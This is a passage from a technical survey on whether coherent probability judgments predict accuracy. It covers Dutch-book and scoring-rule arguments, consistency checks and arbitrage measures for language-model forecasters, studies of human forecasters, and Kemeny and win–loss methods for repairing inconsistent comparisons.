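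Philosophers have used Dutch books to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the objections. An incoherent forecaster can refuse to bet, or may meet a bettor who takes the wrong side and guarantees the forecaster a win. Mathematical claims are another problem. A number is either prime or it isn't, so anyone who gives "this number is prime" a probability of 0.5 is open to a sure loss, yet 0.5 may be a sensible answer from someone who hasn't had time to find out. An examiner can therefore count a violation more heavily against a forecaster when the relation between the questions is obvious, as it is between A and "not A".

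### Why a coherent forecast always does better

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce objects that a betting loss is a practical reason to be coherent, but we want a reason connected with truth. Squared error provides one, because moving from any incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome.

Let p be the list of stated probabilities and v the list of what happens, with 1 for each event that occurs and 0 for each that doesn't. The total squared error is |p − v|², the squared distance between the two lists. De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible v's, with the probabilities of the outcomes as weights. The coherent set therefore contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let q be the point in it nearest to p, by ordinary straight-line distance.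 Then

|p − v|² = |p − q|² + |q − v|² − 2(p − q)·(v − q)

The product (p − q)·(v − q) can't be positive. If it were, a small step from q towards v would stay inside the coherent set and come closer to p, so q wouldn't be the nearest point. It follows that

|p − v|² ≥ |p − q|² + |q − v|²

The coherent forecast q therefore beats p by at least |p − q|², whatever happens. The nearest coherent pair to the forecast of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for "not A" is 0.6 and 0.4.

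| | Squared error of 0.7 and 0.5 | Squared error of 0.6 and 0.4 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.02 |
| A doesn't happen | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.02 |

The guarantee applies only to the total error. If A happens, the error on A rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and the improvement comes entirely from the other forecast. The right probabilities might even have been 0.7 and 0.3, in which case the original 0.7 needed no correction. Projection to the nearest coherent forecast can serve as a repair, but it doesn't identify the faulty number. Here it also removes only 0.02 of the error, out of 0.34 if A happens or 0.74 if it doesn't, because the examiner can see only the part that breaks coherence, as with the graded comparisons of rivers.

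The improvement can be larger than the guaranteed minimum. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) discusses a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must happen if the first does, such as a team winning a tournament and reaching the final. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both. The total squared error falls by 0.08, the guaranteed minimum, if the team wins the final or never reaches it, and by 0.48 if the team reaches the final and loses.

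Predd and colleagues prove the same result for every *proper scoring rule*, meaning a continuous rule under which forecasters expect the best score only when they state the probability they believe. They also prove that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome, so a forecast is incoherent exactly when some other forecast is certain to beat it.

The choice of scoring rule matters, though. Absolute error isn't proper, because someone who believes A has probability 0.6 can lower their expected penalty by announcing 0.65. Assigning 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A gives a total error of 0.8 if A happens and 1.2 if it doesn't, the same as assigning 0.6 and 0.4. No coherent pair has a lower total error than the incoherent 0.7 and 0.5 in both cases.

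The nearest coherent forecast varies even among proper scoring rules. Hess and Levine describe how each rule has its own measure of distance, and moving to the nearest coherent forecast is guaranteed to improve the score by at least that distance. With logarithmic scoring, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 move to about 0.604 and 0.396. An examiner can therefore prove that a set of forecasts could be improved, but the size of the improvement and the best replacement depend on the scoring rule.

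### Ten checks and two measures

The linear program needs a full list of possible outcomes, which is easy to write for ranges of stock returns but hard for assorted questions about politics and science. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead applies ten checks to small groups of related questions. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each check on questions from forecasting websites.

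| Check | Condition | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B are equivalent | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | 27% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% |
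| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% |

In the last check, P(not B) is 1 − P(B); the forecaster doesn't state it separately. GPT-4o wrote the compound questions, and another model call rejected those without the intended logical form. Any faulty "negation" that got through would count against the forecaster, so faulty questions may have caused a few of the failures.

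Hardly any forecaster satisfies an equation exactly, so Paleka and colleagues needed a measure of how bad each violation is. Their *arbitrage measure* limits the bettor's profit in a different way from Andrews and Sarkar's. It assumes a market maker whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and change as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q gets ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and a negative result is a loss. The measure is the largest total that the trader can guarantee by choosing new prices. For the negation check it is

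−2 ln( √(P(A) × (1 − P(not A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not A)) )

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, this is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for failing a check. That is equivalent to giving the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

The logarithmic measure is higher for the same gap when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for A and 0.01 for "not A" also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit would be 0.05 for either pair. But the logarithmic measure is about 0.057 for the second pair, more than five times as high as for the first. The first pair puts the chance of A at either 50% or 40%, whereas the second puts the chance of "not A" at either 11% or 1%, a much bigger disagreement about the odds.

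The second measure, which they call *frequentist*, allows for noise. It imagines a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happened. Such a forecaster's answers would differ slightly from the true probabilities, and the differences would be independent from question to question. For negation, the measure is

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001)

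The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which would happen to the imaginary forecaster only about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.128 and just pass, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 fail.

Paleka and colleagues chose 400 to give the two measures similar thresholds, and didn't estimate it from how much any real forecaster's answers vary. A failure therefore shows more inconsistency than this imaginary forecaster would produce, but noise could still be the cause if the real forecaster's answers vary more.

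The ten checks differ in strictness partly because some are equations and others only set limits. A forecaster who picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would pass the consequence check half the time and the "and" and "or" checks one time in six each, but would almost never satisfy an equation exactly. o1-mini failed the "and" and consequence checks least often, and both only set limits.

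Multiplication can also hide errors. If the other two factors in the chained conditional are 0.3 each, an error of 0.1 in the first changes the product by only 0.009. This may be why o1-mini failed that check only 30% of the time by the arbitrage measure, but 45% of the time by the frequentist measure, which accounts for the size of the factors.

Some checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The same forecaster also passes the consequence, "and", "or" and and-or checks, and fails only three of the ten, the "but" check and the two conditional checks. The conditional checks were also among those most closely related to accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' data.

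### What passing every test shows

A forecaster can pass all ten checks and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that only one can win. For any two of them, it puts the chance that both win at 0 and the chance that either wins at 100%. Each pair looks coherent, and the forecaster passes all ten checks on questions about these candidates if its answers to the conditional questions are consistent with these numbers. But the three chances add up to 150%. A bettor who sells the forecaster a third of a $1 ticket on each candidate collects 50 cents and pays out at most 33.

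The linear program catches this because it considers all the forecasts together. Andrews builds a general argument on that fact. De Finetti's theorem is one of several *representation theorems*, which prove that some well-defined objective or belief could explain a pattern of behaviour if and only if the behaviour obeys certain rules. The "only if" half justifies ordinary consistency checks, since any coherent forecaster must pass them. The "if" half shows when to stop checking. If the arbitrage profit is zero, some distribution fits all the forecasts, so no further test of the same answers could find them incoherent.

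Andrews extends the argument to choices. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases at known prices could come from someone pursuing a consistent goal if and only if it contains no preference cycles of a certain kind. Echenique and Saito proved a similar theorem for beliefs and preferences together, using choices between investments that pay off in different circumstances. Andrews recommends giving an AI model the same role throughout each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that its answers as a weather forecaster and as a grocery shopper should agree.

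None of these theorems determines which distribution or goal a model ought to have. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. It gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows from this and 0 to everything that conflicts with it. Its arbitrage profit is zero on any set of events, because its probabilities are coherent even though they put all their weight on one absurd outcome.

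The accuracy result doesn't count against such a forecaster either. It guarantees that each incoherent forecast has a better coherent alternative, but other coherent forecasts can be worse. If A happens, the incoherent forecast of 0.7 and 0.5 has a total squared error of 0.34. A coherent forecaster who was certain that A wouldn't happen has a total of 2, the worst possible.

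## Whether incoherent answers are less accurate

A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong, so the theorems about bets and squared error don't show how useful coherence is as a sign of accuracy. Researchers have tested this by scoring forecasts against outcomes they already knew. Their results help show whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate, and whether a single forecaster's incoherent answers tend to be the wrong ones.

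Coherence can predict which models are more accurate without predicting which of a model's answers are wrong. For example, stronger models might be both more coherent and more accurate, while each model is wrong equally often in its coherent and incoherent answers. An examiner could then use coherence to choose a model, but not to decide which of its answers to distrust. Conversely, contradictions could indicate which answers are wrong within every model, even if the models that contradict themselves most are no less accurate overall.

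### More coherent models

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' Brier scores and their violations of each check, by both of the paper's measures of violation. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

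| Check | Arbitrage, websites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, websites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
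| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Many of these correlations are unreliable. With sixteen forecasters, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and two versions of the same model aren't fully independent. The −0.36 for negation is therefore poor evidence that consistent models forecast worse. The expected evidence check gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.77 on the same questions, depending on the measure. The two conditional checks are the most convincing, because their correlations are at least 0.69 in all four columns. One plausible reason is that a forecaster can't pass them by answering 50% to everything, which is enough to pass seven of the other eight checks.

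Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Including very weak models would have made the correlations look stronger. They also mention an earlier study that found little or no correlation between models' consistency across paraphrases and their accuracy on a set of factual questions.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in September 2026. They ranked their 15 models by average arbitrage profit and by Brier score on 100 stock-days (each is one stock on one date). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold between models, but Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

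Brier scores varied so little partly because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who always gave the frequencies that curve implies for the 14 events would have an average Brier score of about 0.205, which is within the models' range. A model could do about as well as the others by stating sensible base rates coherently. That is much easier than forecasting an election, and the 0.91 may not hold for questions about which forecasters can know much more.

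Incoherence also adds to the Brier score directly, though the guaranteed amount is small. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the arbitrage profit. The least coherent model had an average profit of 0.199, so its total error would fall by at least about 0.04 over 14 events, or 0.003 per event, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst Brier scores.

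Some of the models may also have been trained on the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar chose dates after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, but the training data of several others extended past those dates. A model that has memorized a stock's performance can give forecasts that are both accurate and perfectly coherent, so memorization alone could produce a correlation between accuracy and coherence.

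Even remarks unrelated to the forecast, such as a mention of that morning's coffee or a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Incoherence increased most when the person asking mentioned feeling optimistic or gave a gut feeling of 70%. If such a guess pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 1.

Adding a news headline about the company also made the forecasts much less coherent, while adding a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made them more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar compared these prompts by coherence rather than accuracy, and a forecaster who has read the news may well be better informed but less coherent. An examiner who wants to rank models by coherence should therefore give them all the same prompt. Even then, Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the ranking would stay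 the same with a different prompt.

### More coherent people, and general ability

Research on people has given mixed results for decades. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier work and described coherence and accuracy as "loosely coupled", because most studies had found only weak connections. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that some of the early experiments could not have found much, because their samples were too small and their two scores treated errors differently. The accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions added up, while the coherence score averaged them, so they cancelled out. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next would have had an average incoherence of zero.

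In their reviews, Mellers and colleagues cite one study as an example of a weak connection between coherence and accuracy, and Collins and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a connection exists. Both can be right, since the correlation can be weak but still present.

Mellers and colleagues looked for a stronger link between coherence and accuracy by giving reasoning problems to "superforecasters", who had been in the most accurate 2% in large tournaments on world politics, and to ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. One problem asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, given the base rate and the test's error rates. The correct answer follows from Bayes' theorem. Among superforecasters, 40% got it right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. The superforecasters who got such problems wrong were generally about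 as far off as everyone else.

In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) used a questionnaire to test whether people can apply the rules of probability, which is different from checking whether their own forecasts contradict one another. People who scored higher were more accurate in three forecasting tournaments, and the scores explained accuracy better than any other personal measure or demographic fact collected. Mellers and colleagues report an objection by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, who doubt that artificial problems given to possibly bored volunteers show anything about good judgment. Defenders of these tests reply that professionals make the same mistakes in their own work.

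General ability could explain part of the relationship if it improves coherence and accuracy separately. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a tournament. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of college students in which intelligence had an average correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If measured intelligence were the only link between coherence and accuracy, their correlation would be only about 0.05 (0.17 × 0.28). Ability probably contributes more than this, because test scores measure it imperfectly.

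General ability is likely to matter more among language models, which differ from one another far more than college students do. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They correlated their forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations with consistency were higher, at 0.62 and 0.49 by the arbitrage measure and 0.85 and 0.66 by the frequentist one, but with so few forecasters the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

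An examiner can use coherence to choose the best of several forecasters without knowing why it predicts accuracy. But the correlation alone gives no reason to expect that making a model more coherent, without making it more capable, will improve its forecasts. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove arbitrage, accuracy didn't reliably improve.

### Coherent and incoherent answers from one model

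Comparing a model's answers with one another largely removes differences in general ability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven models, using questions whose true probabilities could be calculated. The test was the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Here X is the event in question, and z runs over the possible states of some hidden fact. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a fictional textile plant will close, and the hidden fact is whether one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful or careless. The prompt gives each source's track record and says how often careful and careless sources are right. Potash asked each model, in separate sessions, for the probability that the plant will close, that the *Gazette* is careful, and that the plant will close if the *Gazette* is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

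0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The model therefore gives the probability of closure in two ways, as a *direct answer* and as a *combined answer* calculated from its other replies. Potash measured the gap between them in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probabilities are near 50%.

A gap can come from unstable answers or from judgments that really conflict. To separate them, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If a model's gap on an item is +0.3 in one wording and −0.3 in another, rewording noise may explain it. If the gap is +0.3 every time, asking again won't remove it. Let r̄ be an item's average gap over the three wordings and σ² the variance of the gap between wordings. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance, so Potash subtracted it:

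persistent gap = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

If the result under the root is negative, the persistent gap counts as zero.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
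| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's would remain. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 tests from 57 items. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were not visibly more or less coherent.

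The conflicts went in different directions. Some items asked about a claim that was true only if several smaller claims were all true. On these, Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their combined answers, as if they overestimated the chance that all the smaller claims were true. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower. For every model except GLM, most of the persistent gap varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove it.

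Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. The next table gives the rank correlation, along with the average error, also in log-odds, for small gaps (at most 0.1) and large gaps (more than 0.5). The last two columns also cover large gaps.

| Model | Correlation of gap with error | Direct error, small gap | Direct error, large gap (cases) | Combined error, large gap | Combined answer closer to truth |
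|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) | 0.12 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) | 1.19 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) | 1.09 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) | 1.03 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) | 1.25 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) | 0.86 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) | 1.41 | 28% |

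Direct answers that were far from the combined answers had two to five times the error of those that were close. But the size of the gap doesn't tell us which answer is more accurate. When the two conflicted, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, and the combined answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's mistakes were mainly in its probabilities for the hidden fact. GLM's two answers were about equally bad, and Grok's direct answers were slightly worse on average. GPT and Opus had too few large gaps to tell which answer was worse.

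A separate set of items tested cause and effect. One described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. That figure was too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slowly charged batteries kept their capacity more often than on the newer line. DeepSeek's separate answers about the two lines were all correct, and together they gave the true figure, 60.5%.

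### What arithmetic and difficulty contribute

Potash points out that part of the correlation between gaps and errors is unavoidable. The gap is the direct answer's error minus the combined answer's error, so a gap of 0.5 means that at least one of the two answers is off by 0.25 or more. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the size of the direct error would be about 0.37. All seven observed correlations are higher, but the 95% intervals for four of them include 0.37.

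This benchmark is only a rough guide. Errors that the two routes share cancel out in the gap, which weakens the forced correlation. If the two routes' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the forced correlation would fall to about 0.17. Differences in difficulty can instead raise the correlation. Half of the families' versions stated every probability, and the rest used words such as "usually". Across all the models, the average error of the direct answers was 0.09 on the numerical versions and 0.69 on the verbal ones, where the gaps also tended to be larger. Potash's correlations pool both kinds, so they partly reflect a difference in difficulty that an examiner could see by reading the questions. Some of the error on the verbal versions also comes from how a model translates such words into numbers.

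An examiner can still use a correlation that arises in these ways, since answers with large gaps are less accurate. The bigger limitation is that some errors leave no gap. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by only 0.08 on average, but its direct answers were off by 0.34, so most of its error must have been common to both routes.

### Coherent and incoherent answers from one person

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used coherence to decide how much weight to give each person in a group average. They asked 58 undergraduates about 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. For each topic, the students gave probabilities that one statement was true, that it was false, that a rival statement was true, and that one or the other was true.

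Suppose a student gives Armstrong 0.8, Aldrin 0.3 and "either" 0.9. The first two add up to 1.1, which is 0.2 too much. The nearest coherent forecast moves each number by about 0.067, so its distance from the student's, ι, is about 0.115. One common rule gives the student a weight of

e^(−βι)

where β controls how heavily incoherence counts. With β = 10, this student has a bit under a third of the weight of someone who is perfectly coherent.

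Karvetski and colleagues used a different rule, which compares each student's ι with the largest in the group. They adjusted the students' probabilities and weighted them by coherence, which improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues later reanalysed the same data to isolate the effect of weighting. They made everyone's answers coherent first, then compared weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting cut the average error by 21.4% in the best of the many combinations of rule, strength and group size they tried. A user who had to choose one combination in advance should expect a somewhat smaller reduction.

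The reanalysis also found that weighting students by their incoherence on the topic itself worked much better than weighting them by their average incoherence on the other 59 topics, which helped only slightly. A contradiction about the moon landing was therefore a sign that the student didn't know about that topic, but much weaker evidence about their general knowledge.

Weighting also worked better when related statements were far apart. In one experiment they came one after another, and in the other each student went through all the other topics before returning to the same one. Students who knew that Armstrong was first could give coherent answers without remembering their earlier ones, but those who were guessing usually couldn't. When the statements came together, even students who were guessing could make their answers coherent. This is another reason to question a language model in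 separate sessions.

Collins and colleagues found an even larger improvement, of up to 38.0%, in data from 2,858 people who had estimated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle. But those people had all the figures they needed to calculate the answers with Bayes' theorem. Anyone who applied it correctly was both coherent and right, so we can infer little from the result about questions where the rules of probability don't determine the answer. The turtle questions also required the same skill, which explains why a person's coherence on one was more useful for weighting their answers to another.

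Weighting by coherence can also favour people whose answers are inaccurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but off by about 25 percentage points on average. Under the strictest weighting, accuracy fell slightly in one condition when the group grew from 25 to 100, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four. Students who were certain that Aldrin was first would cause the same problem. Karvetski and colleagues had found that the method worked better without the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, because people who have no idea and answer 50% to both satisfy that rule by accident.

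### Expertise without known answers

The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index tries to identify experts without using probabilities or correct answers. It assumes that good judges respond differently to different cases (*discrimination*) and similarly when the same case comes up again (*consistency*). The index divides the variance between cases by the variance between repeated answers to the same case:

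index = mean square between cases / mean square within cases

Suppose someone estimates the lengths of three rivers twice. The estimates are 900 and 1,100 km for the first, 1,900 and 2,100 km for the second, and 2,900 and 3,100 km for the third. The mean square is 2,000,000 between rivers and 20,000 within them, so the index, which is the ratio of the two, is 100. Because the index is a ratio, a person can't score well by giving every river the same length, which would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't discriminate between the rivers. The index can't detect a systematic error, though. It could still be 100 if all six estimates were twice as long, or if the person were judging the rivers' fame instead of their length.

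Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced golfers putted towards targets, and the index correlated strongly with how close they came. The index did less well at first in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009), where qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in various weather scenarios. The pilots discriminated best between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly.

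Pauley and colleagues suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so they repeated the study with only qualified pilots and added a task to interfere with memory. This time the index was related to flight experience. That comparison is weaker than the golfer comparison, because an experienced pilot may still misjudge the weather.

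## Finding and correcting the false claim

A cycle of comparisons proves that at least one claim is false, but it gives no reason to suspect one claim more than the others. To identify the false claim, an examiner has to assume something about how the system makes mistakes, and a wrong assumption can lead the examiner to change a true claim.

### The most likely order

Suppose the system's errors are independent, and it gets every comparison right with the same probability p, which is more than one half. If a ranking contradicts k of its N answers, and that ranking is the true one, the probability of getting exactly those answers is

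p^(N−k) × (1 − p)^k

Suppose each answer is independently correct with probability p. Each additional answer that a ranking contradicts multiplies the probability of getting those answers, if that ranking is true, by (1 − p)/p, which is 1/9 when p is 0.9. If all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, the most likely one is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. To identify it, the examiner only needs to know that p is greater than one half.

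Voting theorists call this *Kemeny's rule*, after the mathematician John Kemeny. With one answer per pair, the calculation is the same as for the lower bound on errors. The bound holds however the errors arose, but identifying the reversed answers as the false ones depends on the assumptions about p.

The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the eighteenth century treated votes as fallible judgments about which decision was best for society. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, confirms that Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking. But Young also shows that, contrary to Condorcet's claim, an option that beats every other by a majority isn't always the one most likely to be best. Several less likely rankings may put a different option first, and their combined probability can exceed that of the most likely ranking. In some situations Borda's rule, which in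 effect counts each option's wins over all comparisons, gives a better estimate of the best option. An examiner who only wants to pick one research plan may therefore do better to count wins.

In the earlier example with six items, the system's false claims were that F beats A and that C beats B. Kemeny's rule corrects the first error but leaves the second, which creates no cycle.

Real errors are more likely between items that are close together, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for this. When the examiner has asked about every pair once, the model's fitted scores rank the items by number of wins. In the same example, A and C tie for first place with four wins each, and E and F tie for last with one each. Kemeny's rule treats F's win over A as an isolated mistake, while the Bradley–Terry model treats it as evidence that A is somewhat weaker, and F somewhat stronger, than their other results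 suggest.

### Breaking a three-way tie

If the only cycle is that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Kemeny's rule can't choose. Three rankings each contradict one answer:

| If the true order is | The false answer is |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C beats A |
| B, C, A | A beats B |
| C, A, B | B beats C |

If the system is right 90% of the time, each of the three orders that would make only one answer false has a 30% chance of being the true one. The three orders that would make two answers false share the remaining 10%. Each answer in the cycle therefore has the same 37% chance of being false, so the examiner still has no reason to suspect one more than the others.

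Confidence can break the tie. If the system has probability pᵢ of being right about pair i, the most likely ranking is the one with the lowest total of

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

over the answers it contradicts. Suppose the system is 95% confident that A beats B, 90% that B beats C and 60% that C beats A. Reversing these answers costs 2.9, 2.2 and 0.4 respectively, so the examiner should reverse the last. The order A, B, C now has a 71% chance of being right, and the chance that "C beats A" is false rises from 40% to 82%.

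These figures are only as reliable as the system's stated confidences. If the system is overconfident about famous rivers, the examiner will tend to keep its false answers about them and reverse true answers about obscure ones.

Asking about another item can also break the tie. Suppose the system's answers are that A beats D, B beats D, and D beats C. Then A, D and C form a second circular triad, and "C beats A" is the only answer in both triads. Reversing it removes every cycle and gives the order A, B, D, C. If the system is right 90% of the time, the chance that "C beats A" is false is now 78%. This works whenever D beats one or two of the original three, because D then forms exactly one new circular triad, which shares exactly one answer with the old one. If D beats all three or loses to all three, the tie remains.

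The extra item helps only if the errors in the new answers are independent. Suppose the true order is B, D, C, A, and the system overrates A in comparisons with B and D but not with C. It will give exactly the answers above, and Kemeny's rule will reverse "C beats A", the only correct answer about A.

### Repairing data for training

Liu and colleagues used a similar repair to clean comparisons before training a language model on them. Their method, REPAIR, ranks items by their *win–loss rate* rather than searching for the Kemeny order. An item's rate is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. The method then derives a coherent set of comparisons from the ranking, including pairs that nobody had compared. In a cycle of three, every item has a rate of zero, so the method treats them as tied.

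The experiment began with people's judgments of which of two summaries was better. Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, producing the kind of independent, equally probable errors that justify Kemeny's rule. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data. The last four columns give percentages on a sample of 200 test cases.

| Training data | Comparisons | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order swap | Negation |
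|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| With flipped labels | 14,800 | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired | 30,900 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, plus negated questions | 61,800 | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

The repair made the model more coherent but no more accurate. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with equal amounts of repaired and unrepaired data, transitivity rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, while agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. Training on thousands of noisy labels may already average out random flips, in which case the repair would add little. There were also only about six comparisons for each set of summaries, so many of the flipped labels probably didn't create a cycle.

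Sparse comparisons also make the ranking method matter more. If A beats B and A beats C, win–loss rates correctly leave B and C tied, while Elo, the chess rating system, ranks one above the other depending on which result it processes first. But win–loss rates also leave B and C tied if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, even though B beat C directly. In practice, Elo and Bradley–Terry gave results close to those of win–loss rates, and agreement with people stayed within about a point of its level on the unrepaired data.

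Coherence did help when a sorting program used the model to compare items. In a second experiment, on the relevance of search results, the repair barely changed the accuracy of single comparisons (74.7% and 75.0%) but raised the correlation between the program's ranking and the reference ranking from 0.58 to 0.61. The reference labels came from GPT-3.5, so this shows closer agreement with another model, not necessarily with people.

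### Repairing beliefs with a constraint solver

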